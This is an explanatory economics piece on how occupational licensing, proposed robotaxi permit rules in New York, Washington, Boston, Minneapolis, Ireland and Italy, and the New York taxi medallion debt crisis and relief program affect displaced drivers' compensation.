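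New entrants earned 8.2% more than grandfathered workers, but they also had much more training. Han and Kleiner calculate that the training alone should have produced a gap of 10.8%. The grandfathered workers therefore earned about 2.6% more than would be expected from their qualifications, and Han and Kleiner treat this difference as a rough measure of these workers' rent.

These figures are approximate because census data don't follow individuals through their careers, so the researchers had to infer who was already working when a law passed. Only about 3% of the workers in the sample were grandfathered. The effects also vary widely by occupation. Physicians gained far more than most, while architects and teachers earned less than comparable workers in occupations that no state licensed.

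For a driver earning $50,000, a 5% gain is $2,500 a year, a fifth of the $12,500 that evidence on displaced workers in Pennsylvania suggests such a driver might lose. The largest gains come only after the grandfathered workers have died, and they go to people who entered under the stricter rules and paid for the training.

### Layoffs and changing occupations

A license can also make a job more secure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 2.0% of license holders were unemployed in 2025, against 4.9% of people with no license or certification. As with wages, much of that gap may come from differences between the people who get licensed and those who don't.

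Blair and Chung (2024), in *Licensure as a Credential*, compared licensed and unlicensed workers in the same industry in the two years before and after the start of the Great Recession and of the COVID-19 recession. They controlled for education, experience and a measure of ability from school subjects such as math and English. Unemployment rose by 1.1 percentage points less among licensed workers than among unlicensed workers in the Great Recession, and by 0.8 points less in the COVID-19 recession.

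Licensed workers had fewer layoffs, and quit rates did not explain the difference. They also did not accept lower pay in return for this security. When Blair and Chung tested a false recession start date in the middle of the calm period before COVID-19, they found no such protection, which suggests that the outcomes of licensed and unlicensed workers were not already diverging.

This protection probably won't extend to automation. Licensed workers are harder to let go in a recession because employers can't legally give their work to cheaper, unlicensed people. But a taxi company can replace its drivers with driverless taxis if the city allows them, because the driver's license requirement applies only to people. And a company that has replaced its drivers has no reason to hire drivers again when demand recovers, as employers do after a recession.

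Licenses also affect which occupations displaced workers can enter. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, uses data on workers from 2015 to 2022 to estimate that licensing reduces a worker's probability of entering an occupation by 2.2 percentage points, or 24%. It finds no significant effect on the probability of leaving. Fees and minimum requirements for age and education account for most of the drop in entry. Han and Kleiner used a different method and studied only occupations that all states license. They found that people entered and left those occupations less often, except for cosmetology.

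Both results are bad news for a taxi driver who needs a new occupation. The German workers who recovered best from plant closures did so partly by switching occupations early, but a driver who wants to become an electrician or a practical nurse faces years of training or a fee just as the income stops. A city could reduce its drivers' losses, and so the compensation they need, by paying for those licenses or persuading the state to shorten the requirements. This would cost money but wouldn't require keeping any robotaxis off the road.

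### From licensing people to licensing machines

All of these gains came from making it harder for people to enter an occupation. A machine permit limits the use of a cheaper substitute for drivers but doesn't restrict who can become a driver, which changes where the money comes from and who pays.

In the invented city, the rent from machine permits could reach $40,000 a year for each displaced driver, many times what Han and Kleiner found for grandfathered workers. If the cost gap between machine and driver were small enough, the rent could instead be less than a license is worth. The licensing studies provide no evidence about which is more likely.

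But part of that gap comes from the premium on a human license. If a driver's $50,000 includes a 15% premium, the premium is worth about $6,500 a year, or $1.30 a trip. Replacing the driver with a machine saves that premium too, so $1.30 of the $8 in rent on each machine trip would come from the human license. Making that license easier to get would lower fares and leave less rent to collect through permits.

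Kleiner and Soltas found that workers bear most of the burden of licensing, largely through training. A machine permit avoids this waste because nobody has to spend a year in training to earn the rent. Riders would bear the burden instead, by paying higher fares. In licensed occupations, better quality offsets most of the price increase, but riders would get no comparable improvement because limiting the number of robotaxis doesn't make any of them safer.

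Workers in the United States faced cheaper competition during the decades of mass immigration from Europe. Carollo and colleagues found that states in that period were more likely to regulate an occupation when immigration had increased competition in it. Before an occupation was regulated, its number of immigrants per native-born worker rose strongly with immigration, and afterward it rose much less. The probability that a state regulated an occupation also rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a professional association there.

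Those laws kept out many new competitors and did not make the rest compensate the workers they displaced. Taxi owners and drivers who organize around a permit scheme would have the same incentive as earlier incumbents to push for a permit limit so low that few robotaxis could operate. A city that wants both robotaxis and compensation would have to set the limit before the people who benefit from a low one can defend it.

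Taxi drivers may also earn little extra because of their licenses. Han and Kleiner cite earlier research finding that local licenses alone are not associated with higher wages, and New York's taxi driver license is local and fairly easy to get. A city that compensated drivers only for the lost value of that license would owe them almost nothing, even if they lost a quarter of their earnings for years.

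## Rules proposed for driverless taxis and whom they would pay

A taxi driver's own license gives little protection against driverless cars, so any compensation drivers receive will depend on the rules lawmakers write for those cars. By December 2026, lawmakers in New York, Washington, Boston and Minneapolis had proposed such rules, but none had become law.

| Proposal | Who would gain | What they would receive |
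|---|---|---|
| New York State, S2688/A793 | Medallion owners | The only licenses for driverless taxis |
| New York City, driverless medallions (2021) | Owner-drivers | The first chance to buy |
| New York City, Intro 94 | Nobody in particular | Depends on the taxi commission |
| Washington, November 2026 | App drivers | Bargaining rights and three years of retraining money |
| Boston and Minneapolis | People hired as monitors | Wages for hours spent in the car |

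### The dispute over Waymo in New York

To run driverless taxis in New York City, a company needs the state to allow cars without a driver and the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission to let them charge for rides. Waymo has neither permission.

In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalizing commercial robotaxi pilots in New York State outside New York City. She withdrew the proposal a month later after an outcry. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes Waymo's exclusion from the city to Mayor Mamdani, the taxi lobby and labor unions. By then Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten other US cities.

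Waymo spent $1.1 million lobbying the state in the first half of 2026. Uber spent $10.3 million and won most of the changes it wanted to car insurance law (Jefferson 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). In September, a new Waymo-backed group began campaigning for self-driving cars on grounds of traffic safety. Its public faces include a former state motor vehicles commissioner (Jefferson 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

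Bhairavi Desai, who leads the Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' union, objected to robotaxis as a threat "to the idea of this job at all" in an interview for Nessen (2026), *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner who runs a research program at Hunter College, fears a repeat of Uber's arrival, when app cars flooded the streets and devastated the yellow cab industry. His team reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles, then retracted the report and published a revision that favored Waymo.

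### A license only medallion owners could get

New York State Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal introduced S2688 in January 2025, and Assemblymember Micah Lasher sponsored the matching bill, A793. The Senate bill would apply to cities of a million or more people, which in practice means New York City. It would bar any autonomous vehicle from operating there as a taxi, livery car or app car until the taxi commission had licensed it as a taxicab.

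The commission would first have to create the license, which it could issue only to medallion owners. It would decide how to hand out the licenses, how many to issue and whether to limit how many one person or company could hold. It would also set standards for safety, insurance and vehicles, including wheelchair access and emissions. Operators would have to report the pickup point, drop-off point, mileage and fare of every trip. The commission could suspend or revoke a license after a hearing.

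For a medallion owner, the bill's strongest feature is that it covers livery and app services as well as taxis, so a robotaxi company could not avoid it the way Uber avoided the medallion system. Robotaxis would still compete with human drivers on the apps, so a medallion would be worth only what a company saves by replacing those drivers.

The bill sets no deadline for the commission to create the license. Until the commission acted, the law would work as a ban, and owners would collect nothing from robotaxis.

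How much owners gained after that would depend on choices the bill leaves to the commission. If every robotaxi needed its own medallion and the commission did not cap robotaxis below the number of medallions, any medallion could be used for a robotaxi, and all medallions would rise in price. If the commission instead issued 2,000 robotaxi licenses, most owners would gain nothing, because companies would need to deal only with the owners who got one. If one medallion entitled its owner to run a whole fleet, Waymo could buy a single medallion and keep nearly all the rent.

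A limit on the number of licenses per owner would also spread the money more widely. With a limit of, say, five, no company could assemble its own fleet. It would have to run cars on behalf of hundreds of small owners and share the income with them. This would raise the cost of doing business and might discourage companies from coming.

Supporters can argue that the bill is fair. Many owners borrowed heavily to buy medallions, some of them sold by the city itself, and the medallions lost most of their value when the city let app cars carry passengers without one. The bill would stop the same thing from happening with robotaxis.

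*S.2688 Hoylman-Sigal / A.793 Lasher*, a memo from the Business Council, a New York employers' association, asks lawmakers to reject the bill. It argues that the bill would create a monopoly, delay safer and more accessible cars, and send investment to other states. It adds that city taxpayers have already funded relief for many medallion owners, and that robotaxi companies should not have to buy medallions to do business because they played no part in the medallion crisis.

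"Monopoly" is an exaggeration while thousands of medallions are for sale or lease and anyone can buy one. The objection about the medallion crisis is better. Medallions now sell for about $100,000, so robotaxis cannot reduce a medallion's resale value by more than that. Any gain to owners beyond that amount would compensate them for losses caused by ride-hailing apps, with money from companies that weren't involved. A scheme to compensate people for robotaxis should exclude those losses, or the city should pay for them separately.

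The memo's strongest objection to the bill is that it would help hedge funds that bought medallions cheaply. They bought after ride-hailing had lowered medallion prices, so they have lost little or nothing.

S2688 has not become law. If it does not pass by the end of 2026, when the legislature's two-year session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Who owns medallions and who drives

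Marblegate, an investment fund, owns more than 2,000 New York City taxi medallions, according to *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (Nessen and Khalifeh, 2026). That is about 15% of the city's roughly 13,200. If the bill raised the price of a medallion by $10,000, the fund would gain at least $20 million.

The same increase would total about $132 million across all medallions. Split equally among the city's 180,000 licensed drivers, that would be about $733 each. Under the bill, most of them would get nothing, because they don't own a medallion.

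Drivers who lease medallions could end up worse off than if the city compensated no one. They pay an owner for the use of a cab, and under S2688 they would have to bid against robotaxi companies for medallions. The owner would earn more whichever bidder won. A driver who lost the cab could switch to an app, but would compete with robotaxis there too.

App drivers, the largest group, would receive nothing either. A limit on robotaxis would slow their replacement but would not pay them anything.

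### Two other plans for New York City

A 2021 proposal would have created a limited number of medallions for driverless cars and given owner-drivers the first chance to buy them. Fleets and investment funds would have had to wait, a restriction that S2688 does not include. The city has never issued such medallions.

The first chance to buy is worth only the difference between the asking price and the medallion's market price. Suppose a driverless medallion could sell for $300,000. An owner-driver who can buy it for $100,000 gains $200,000 by reselling it, but gains nothing if the city charges the full $300,000. The proposal therefore compensates drivers only if the city sells at a discount, and only those who can raise the money. Borrowing to buy medallions already ruined many of these drivers. The new medallions would also compete with the old ones, so an owner-driver who couldn't afford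 one would lose income and get nothing in return.

Councilmember Gale Brewer introduced Intro 94 in January 2026. It would require the taxi commission to make rules for autonomous taxis on licensing, safety, vehicle standards, insurance, and trip and fare reporting. S2688 lists most of the same subjects, but intro.nyc's summary of Intro 94, *Licensing and use of autonomous vehicles as taxis* (2026), does not mention reserving licenses for medallion owners. The bill had seven sponsors and was still in committee in early December.

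If the council passed Intro 94 in this form, the commission would almost entirely decide who gains. Within its legal powers, it could require robotaxis to have medallions, license every company that passed a safety test, or charge for licenses and spend the money on drivers. Medallion owners and robotaxi companies would have strong reasons to lobby the commission. App drivers, who are numerous but harder to organize, could lose the most by not lobbying.

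### Washington's limit of 800 cars

Washington came closest to combining a limit on driverless taxis with money for drivers. In May 2026, Councilmember Charles Allen introduced the *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* in the Council of the District of Columbia. An operator would have paid $1 million to apply and another $5 million for a three-year permit, on top of a charge of 15 cents a mile. After January 2028, the transportation department could have let an operator expand beyond 200 vehicles if it approved the operator's plan for parking, empty trips and citywide service.

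Allen's revised version of November 9 set stricter limits on the number of vehicles but lowered the fees. It allowed 200 vehicles per operator and 800 citywide, and only a new law could have raised those limits (Rogers 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). The application fee fell to $15,000, the permit went from a flat $5 million to $750 per vehicle, and the mileage charge fell by half to 7.5 cents. An operator with 200 cars would have paid $165,000 to start instead of $6 million.

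After covering its own costs, the city would have spent half the remaining revenue on public transit. For the first three years, it would have spent a quarter on retraining displaced rideshare drivers for jobs in the autonomous vehicle industry and a quarter on improving transportation for disabled people. After that, none of the revenue would have gone to drivers.

Under the invented city's assumptions, 800 robotaxis that each make 10,000 three-mile trips a year would cover 24 million miles. The May charge would have raised $3.6 million a year, including $1.8 million for drivers. The November charge would have raised $1.8 million, including at most $450,000 for drivers. Because the limit would keep the cars too few to push fares down, they would earn $8 of rent per trip, or $64 million a year above their costs, and the operators would have kept almost all of it under either charge.

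These are not estimates for Washington, where the cost gap could be much smaller, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A city that limits the number of machines and sells the permits for $750 each gives the rent to whichever companies get them. Auctioning the 800 places would have collected more of that rent without changing how many cars could operate.

The revised bill instead offered drivers the right to organize and bargain collectively. Independent contractors generally lack that right under federal labor law, and no other city had tied it to robotaxis. Contractors who repair and maintain the cars would have gained it too. Bargaining can raise the pay of people who are still driving, and the limit of 800 cars would have protected many of their jobs while they bargained, but it doesn't help drivers who have already lost their work. Higher pay would also give companies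 more reason to replace drivers once the city raised the limit, because it widens the cost gap between drivers and machines.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, objected to the limit. Its *Testimony on Washington DCs Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act* recommended a fleet limit of at least 600 vehicles and a mileage charge on all rideshare trips, with or without a human driver. Charging all trips makes sense for reducing traffic, since a human-driven car takes up as much road as a driverless one, but it works badly as a way to compensate drivers because they would help pay for their own compensation.

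The council's transportation committee killed the bill on November 12, three days after the date of the revised version (Bash 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

### Human monitors in Boston and Minneapolis

Boston city councilors proposed an ordinance in October 2025 that would ban self-driving cars until the city had studied their effect on rideshare drivers' jobs. Even after the study, each car would need a human operator on board who could intervene. Claims Journal reported that the chair of the committee reviewing the proposal said it needed more work before a vote. The ordinance has not become law. After opposition from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers, the state of Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalized driverless rideshare services (Wilkins 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to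 Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*).

The Minneapolis council went further on October 1, 2026, when it passed an ordinance that would have required a monitor, a licensed driver with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Mayor Frey explained his veto the next day in an interview with FOX 9 (Longworth (2026), in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). Frey called the measure a back-door ban, and Waymo described it in nearly the same words to Rogelberg.

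The council voted seven to five to override the veto on October 15, short of the nine votes needed, CBS News reported in *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Supporters plan to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026), and neighboring St. Paul has asked its planning commission to study possible rules, including worker protections.

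Whether a monitor rule amounts to a ban depends on the monitor's pay. In the invented city, a driverless trip costs $12 and a trip with a driver costs $20. A monitor who earned the driver's $10 a trip would raise the cost of a robotaxi trip to $22, and no company would enter. If the monitor earned $7 a trip, the robotaxi trip would cost $19, just less than a taxi. A driver who became a monitor would then earn $35,000 a year instead of $50,000, and riders would save at most a dollar a trip.

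The Minneapolis rule required only the minimum wage for monitors, so it might have left companies some room to operate. But the more room it left them, the less the monitors would have earned. Companies could also have hired anyone as a monitor, with no preference for drivers who had lost fares, so a 60-year-old taxi driver with 30 years of experience would have had the same claim to the job as a new applicant.

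### Reserving or sharing new licenses in Ireland and Italy

In 2000, the Irish government made regulations that would have given existing taxi license holders the new licenses it planned to issue. Dublin had fewer than 3,000 taxis at the end of the 1990s, and owners could sell their licenses for tens of thousands of pounds. Drivers of hackneys, cars that can accept bookings but not street hails, challenged the plan in *Humphrey v Minister for the Environment*.

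The High Court struck down the plan in October 2000. It held that the minister's power to regulate taxis did not include the power to limit their number, and that the plan discriminated indirectly against citizens of other European Union countries because nearly all existing holders were Irish. The government responded the following month by opening taxi licensing to all qualified applicants. Holders had expected a second license, but the change ended the scarcity that made their first one valuable.

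S2688 would avoid the first of those problems, because the state legislature itself would reserve the licenses for medallion owners. A taxi commission that did the same on its own initiative, under a general instruction like Intro 94, would be more exposed to a claim that it had exceeded its powers. American courts would apply different discrimination law, but New York's app drivers could reasonably make a complaint similar to the hackney drivers' and ask why only medallion owners should profit from a technology that threatens everyone who drives for hire.

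Italy chose to give existing taxi license holders the proceeds from new licenses rather than the licenses themselves. A 2006 law allowed cities to sell taxi licenses outside their usual quotas and required them to pass at least 80% of the proceeds to the city's existing holders. A 2023 law allowed larger cities and those with airports to increase the number of licenses by up to 20%, with all of the proceeds going to existing holders. Neither law required cities to issue new licenses.

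Under the 2023 law, if a city increases its licenses by 20% and sells the new ones at price P, each existing holder receives 0.2P and keeps a license worth P.

Holder's total after the sale = 1.2 × P

A holder whose license was worth €100,000 gains if the license price stays above about €83,000. If the extra competition pushed the price down to €70,000, the holder would have €84,000 in total, a loss of €16,000.

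Robotaxis could lower the price of a human-driven taxi license much more than a 20% increase in taxis would. A city that used the Italian method for robotaxis would have to either keep robotaxi permits scarce enough to sell at a high price or compensate license holders for only part of their loss.

The Italian method gets money to drivers because Italian law generally prevents one person from accumulating taxi licenses, and the holder normally drives the cab. If New York copied it and paid per medallion, about 15% of the money would go to Marblegate. The city could avoid this by paying each owner for only one medallion, or by paying only owners who drive, but drivers who lease and app drivers would still get nothing.

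### Permits that would reach drivers

To reach everyone who loses work, a city would have to tie the payment to the person who drives. It could give each eligible driver a personal share in the machine permits, which the driver could lease to a robotaxi company but not sell, so investors could not accumulate shares. Each share would end when the driver died or the scheme expired. San Francisco's old medallions were also personal, but holders had to keep driving to keep them, a condition that can't apply to shares meant to compensate people for losing that work.

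The city would need to decide who counts as a driver. If every license holder received an equal share, people who rarely drive would be paid as much as those who drive full time. Trip records would be a better basis because they show how much each person worked. The city could also set a cutoff date earlier than the plan's announcement, so that nobody could sign up just to collect. Someone who drove full time for five years would receive several times as much as someone who drove on occasional weekends.

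Paying more people makes each payment smaller. Suppose New York allowed 10,000 robotaxis and each produced $20,000 of rent a year. The total of $200 million would pay 180,000 license holders $1,111 each. If each car did the work of two drivers, about 20,000 people would lose their jobs, and the same money would pay them $10,000 each. If the money were split equally among all license holders, most of it would therefore go to people who were still working.

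The city could limit payments to drivers who leave the trade by letting them lease out a share only after giving up their taxi driver's license. If each car replaced two drivers, two surrendered licenses would allow one robotaxi. The number of robotaxis would then grow only as fast as drivers chose to leave, and in the invented city each departing driver would receive $40,000 a year. Drivers near retirement would probably go first, and some would have retired anyway, so some of the money would not replace lost earnings. Fares would also stay at $20 while the scheme lasted, so riders would have a reason to want it to end soon.

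If few drivers gave up their licenses, few robotaxis could operate, so the city might need to set a minimum number of permits that rose each year. It would also have to decide what happens to the permit when a driver dies. If the permit ended, the number of robotaxis would fall along with the number of drivers. The robotaxi should be able to keep operating, with the payment either ending or going into a fund for the remaining drivers.

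A fund could also pay drivers without a permit system. Since 2009, New York has collected a 50-cent surcharge on yellow cab rides for its transit agency, raising about $24 million a year. In October 2026, the Taxi Workers Alliance, Uber and Marblegate jointly asked the governor and mayor to put that money into a health fund for drivers, after four yellow cab drivers died on the job over the summer, Nessen and Khalifeh reported. State lawmakers would have to approve the change.

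A similar charge on robotaxi rides could pay drivers whether they own, lease or work through an app, and it would raise more as robotaxis took over more trips. But $24 million a year is only $133 for each of the city's 180,000 license holders. That could help pay for health care for some of them, but replacing a lost income would take a charge of several dollars a trip.

One clear disadvantage of personal shares is that a driver who wants $30,000 now to train as an electrician or pay off a debt can't raise it by selling the share. The city could let drivers exchange part of the share for a lump sum from the fund, but it should not let them borrow against it. Many of New York's owner-drivers lost their medallions because they had borrowed against them.

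## How borrowing against taxi medallions ruined New York drivers

A driver could borrow hundreds of thousands of dollars against a medallion because its price included income expected decades into the future. Economists call it capitalization when the price of a permit includes the rent that buyers expect from it.

In the invented city, each displaced driver's share of the machine permits earns up to $40,000 a year. A buyer won't pay the full $40,000 for income that arrives ten years from now, because a smaller sum invested today would grow to that amount. For a permit that earns R a year for T years, the most a buyer should pay is:

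Price = R(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly return the buyer could get elsewhere, and e is about 2.718. If the permit never expires, its price is R/r. At 5%, that is $800,000, since $800,000 invested at 5% also yields $40,000 a year. The term e^(−rT) is the share of a permanent permit's price that comes from income after year T. For T = 10 it is 61%, so a ten-year permit is worth the other 39%, or about $315,000.

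Buyers may also expect the rent to grow. If they expect 3% growth a year and use a 5% discount rate, they value the permit as if the rent were constant and the discount rate were 2%.

| Permit lasts | Price if rent stays at $40,000 | Price if buyers expect 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $177,000 | $190,000 |
| 10 years | $315,000 | $363,000 |
| 20 years | $506,000 | $659,000 |
| Permanently | $800,000 | $2,000,000 |

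Buyers' hope that taxi income will grow adds 15% to the price of a ten-year permit and 150% to the price of a permanent one. Nobody can check a forecast of taxi income forty years ahead, so optimism can greatly raise the price of a permanent permit, which can then fall just as far.

### Why later buyers gain nothing

Suppose a driver receives a permanent permit for free and sells it for $800,000. The buyer borrows the whole price at 5% and pays $40,000 a year in interest, which uses up all the extra income from the permit. A buyer who paid from savings would do no better, because the same money would have earned $40,000 a year elsewhere. Riders keep paying the higher fare, but the new owner makes only an ordinary living.

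If the city then lifts the limit, the first owner still has the $800,000. The buyer has a worthless permit and a large debt, and therefore a strong reason to fight the change. The economist Gordon Tullock named this problem the transitional gains trap in a 1975 article. Protection enriches its first holders, their successors earn normal returns, and ending it hurts people who never profited from it.

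A permit with an end date mostly avoids this problem. Someone who pays $315,000 for a ten-year permit expects it to be worth $177,000 halfway through and nothing at the end. If the limit on permits ends on schedule, no owner loses anything they paid for.

### From $5,000 to $1 million

New York's medallions did not expire. Jacobs (2022), in *Distressed Drivers*, traces their price from $5,000 in 1950 to around $70,000 in 1980 and $125,000 in 1990. A 1979 rule change helped raise the price by letting fleet owners lease out cabs by the day, which gave owners a guaranteed income and left drivers to pay for gas and bear the losses on slow shifts. People could now collect rent on a medallion without ever driving, and by the end of the century fewer than 30% of cabdrivers owned one.

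The city then began selling medallions itself, and Mayors Rudy Giuliani and Michael Bloomberg both used the sales to help fill budget gaps. In the mid-2000s the city sold 1,000 new medallions, which it advertised as a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity", and bids passed $300,000. In 2014, when Uber was already operating in New York, the city auctioned another 350 for $359 million, just over $1 million each.

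The price of a medallion rose from $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014, or about 14% a year (Schisgall 2024, *'I Don't See No Future'*). In December 2012, individual owners paid $760,000 to $850,000, while companies that bought medallions in pairs paid as much as $1.125 million apiece (NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission, *December 2012 Medallion Transfers*).

Falling interest rates can justify part of such a rise. A permanent income of $40,000 is worth $800,000 at a discount rate of 5% and $1.33 million at 3%. But at 5%, a medallion priced at $1 million has to bring in $50,000 a year of rent on top of normal pay for driving. Jacobs interviewed an owner-driver named Alix, whose friends had promised that he could earn as much as $50,000 a year in total. At prices near $1 million, buyers were mostly betting that they could later sell for more.

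### Loans that worked only while prices rose

Alix, an immigrant from Haiti, bought his medallion in 2006 for $385,000 and borrowed all of it. His friends told him he could sell it and retire in fifteen or twenty years. When the medallion's value passed $500,000, his lender let him borrow about $100,000 more, which helped pay for a car and his daughter's wedding.

Many owners borrowed against their medallions to buy homes or pay for their children's education. According to Schisgall, they often took three- or five-year loans that ended in a balloon payment, with most of the debt due at once. No cabdriver could pay that from fares. Owners planned to refinance when the loan ended or, at worst, sell the medallion, and both options depended on the medallion's price.

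Loans that required little or no repayment of the principal also pushed the price up. A driver who can spare $20,000 a year can pay the interest on a $400,000 loan at 5%. If the lender also requires repayment over 25 years, the same $20,000 supports a loan of only about $285,000. Interest-only terms therefore let a driver borrow 40% more on the same income, and when every bidder can do so, the extra money goes to the seller through a higher price. Lorenzo Ponce, another driver Schisgall interviewed, bought a $550,000 medallion in 2009 with $100,000 down and still owed more than $400,000 fifteen years later.

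Jacobs describes how larger lenders gradually replaced the small ones that had traditionally financed medallions. The federal regulator of credit unions had exempted medallion loans from rules such as the 20% down payment requirement, and the city's taxi commission had stopped reviewing how buyers raised their money.

In May 2019 the *New York Times* published an investigation by Brian Rosenthal. According to Jacobs, it concluded that a group of industry leaders had inflated medallion prices for years, urged buyers to borrow as much as possible, charged them heavy fees, and had them sign away legal rights and most of their monthly income. Schisgall explains that one way to inflate prices was to finance purchases at above-market prices. Industry veterans told Schisgall that the bubble would have burst even without Uber.

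The state's attorney general, Letitia James, then investigated the city's part in the crisis. In February 2020, she accused the taxi commission of promoting medallions as a sound investment when it had reason to know that their prices were inflated, and demanded $810 million from the city for the owners. Her accusation was not a court finding, and the owners' own lawsuits failed. But the city profited from high prices when it auctioned medallions, and it was also responsible for protecting the buyers.

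### How fast the price fell

Uber gave two million rides in New York from April to June 2014 and eight million in the same months of 2015. Yellow cab rides fell by about 10%, from 42 million to 38 million. The price of a medallion fell by about 40% over roughly the same period, from more than $1 million to around $600,000, because buyers expected taxis to keep losing riders. By 2018 it was $160,000.

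Jacobs reports that drivers' yearly earnings fell by about $10,000 between 2013 and 2016. An owner without debt could have survived that, but one with a $500,000 loan at 5% owed $25,000 a year in interest before paying for gas. Such an owner could no longer refinance because the medallion was worth less than the loan. Alix, by then over 70, worked longer hours to keep up his payments until the pandemic forced him to stop driving in March 2020.

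By May 2019 more than 950 medallion owners had filed for bankruptcy. Of the 106 sales of unrestricted medallions in October 2018, 99 were foreclosures (Shenwick, 2018, *October 2018 TLC medallion sales*). At least eight drivers died by suicide in 2018 (Khalifeh, 2026, *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty*). According to Jacobs, three of them owned medallions and had overwhelming loans. The loss of fares also hurt drivers who had never bought a medallion.

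The average medallion price bottomed out at $79,106 in May 2021 and recovered to $137,330 a year later, according to Daus in *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*. It has since fallen to around $100,000. Marblegate Capital, the largest medallion lender, reports an average of $106,860 for 2025, excluding foreclosures and estate sales, in its annual *Form 10-K* filed in March 2026.

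Even that is hard to explain by what medallions earn now. At the end of 2024, 3,885 of the city's 13,587 medallions were in storage, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Office of Financial Stability Annual Report 2024*. With more than a quarter of medallions unused, the limit on their number barely restricts anyone and should produce little economic rent. Buyers may be paying for income they expect later, possibly from robotaxis. Marblegate has told its investors that medallions could become meaningfully more valuable if a law required self-driving cars to hold them.

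### The Medallion Relief Program

The city's first rescue plan, in 2021, offered lenders a $20,000 grant for each driver whose loan they restructured, plus up to $9,000 toward the driver's monthly payments. The Taxi Workers Alliance said this was too little to change any lender's mind. Its members occupied the area outside City Hall for 45 days and went on hunger strike for 15 of them, according to *Testimony by Bhairavi Desai, Executive Director of New York Taxi Workers Alliance*, a transcript on citymeetings.nyc.

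In November 2021 the city, the union and Marblegate agreed on a larger version, which took effect in late 2022. Participating lenders cut each loan of $200,000 or more to $200,000. The city then paid $30,000 of each loan, so the driver owed $170,000. The NYC Mayor's Office announced in September 2022 that drivers would repay this within 25 years, at no more than 7.3% interest and $1,234 a month. The new loans had no balloon payment.

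The city also took over much of the lender's risk. Drivers no longer had to guarantee the loan personally, so a lender could take the medallion but not the driver's home or savings. If a driver stopped paying, the lender could draw on a reserve fund, for which the city set aside $50 million. Officials called this a city guarantee, but Marblegate warns its investors that legally it is not one. The city must seek more money if the fund falls below half of a year's loan payments, but has no obligation to repay the loans.

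By the end of 2024, the program had forgiven $473 million in debt for 2,042 owners, an average of $232,000 each, according to the taxi commission's report. The grants had cost the city $65.8 million. The grants and the reserve fund together equal about a third of what the city collected from the 2014 auction alone.

The $473 million probably overstates what lenders gave up. Marblegate forgave $236.6 million, but it had bought its loans at a steep discount, mostly after borrowers had stopped paying, and it received $44.5 million in city grants. For drivers, the important changes were the smaller monthly payment and the end of the personal guarantee.

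A driver who makes every payment for 25 years will still pay about $370,000, while the medallion sells for around $100,000. The average driver takes home between $40,000 and $58,000 before taxes, Khalifeh reports, so payments of $14,808 a year are also a heavy burden.

Many owners have therefore stopped paying. Commissioner David Do told the city council that 419 medallions in the enhanced program, about a fifth of the total, were at least 90 days in default, according to citymeetings.nyc's early 2025 transcript, *Overview and impact of the Taxi Medallion Owner Relief Program*. Do said the city had always expected some owners to abandon their loans once it guaranteed them. At the end of 2025, 31.4% of Marblegate's relief loans by value were in default.

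An owner in the third year of the repayment schedule still owes about $162,000. If the medallion sells for $107,000, the lender can claim the remaining $55,000 from the reserve fund. The fund also covers the monthly payments on delinquent loans until the lender forecloses. Marblegate had relief loans on 1,318 medallions. Payments were delinquent on about 29% of them, or roughly 380, and covering $1,234 a month for each would take up to $5.7 million a year from a fund that held $30.2 million.

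### Drivers whose lenders refused

The city could not force lenders to join the program. In 2024 the union estimated that 250 to 400 drivers were still outside it, and in May 2025 it counted about 200 remaining loans. Applications closed in April 2024, and the city stopped completing deals at the end of that year.

Some lenders had made the original loans at the height of the bubble, and others had bought the loans cheaply and wanted cash soon. The manager of one lender, S & R Medallion, told Schisgall that it would not commit itself for 25 years. S & R offered Dorothy LeConte, a driver who had joined the hunger strike, her medallion for $130,000 in cash. Otherwise she would still owe more than $200,000. Another lender, OSK, announced in March 2022 that it would join. Two months later it sued the union over the union's protests, then dropped the suit and stayed out.

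Borrowers who kept up their payments had the least bargaining power. Dawood Mian, who runs a blog about the industry, pointed out to Schisgall that a lender receiving $3,000 a month from each driver has no reason to accept $1,234. A driver who worked seven days a week to keep paying, as Ponce did, could end up worse off than one who defaulted early and whose lender gave up on full repayment.

The program also came too late for owners who had already lost their medallions. Jacobs urged the city to help former owners who had gone bankrupt and to buy back medallions.

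### What to blame on the permits and what on the lenders

Reckless lending does not explain why medallions became expensive in the first place, since their price had risen from $10 to $125,000 by 1990, long before the peak. It also does not explain why the price collapsed. The City of Chicago's *2014 Medallion Transfer Prices* (2015) lists sales in early 2014 mostly between $290,000 and $370,000. Its *2018 Medallion Transfer Prices* (2018) lists them at $30,000 to $40,000, a drop of about 90%, at least as steep as New York's. The Philadelphia Parking Authority's *Applications Completed in September 2025* (2025) lists medallion sales at $15,000.

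Any permanent, transferable permit can lose most of its value, even if the owner has no debt. A New York driver who paid $1 million in cash for a medallion in 2014 would have lost more than $800,000 by 2018. Enforcing the 20% down payment that regulators waived would not have protected a driver who borrowed to buy at the peak either. That driver would have lost the $200,000 deposit and still owed most of the $800,000 loan on a medallion worth $160,000.

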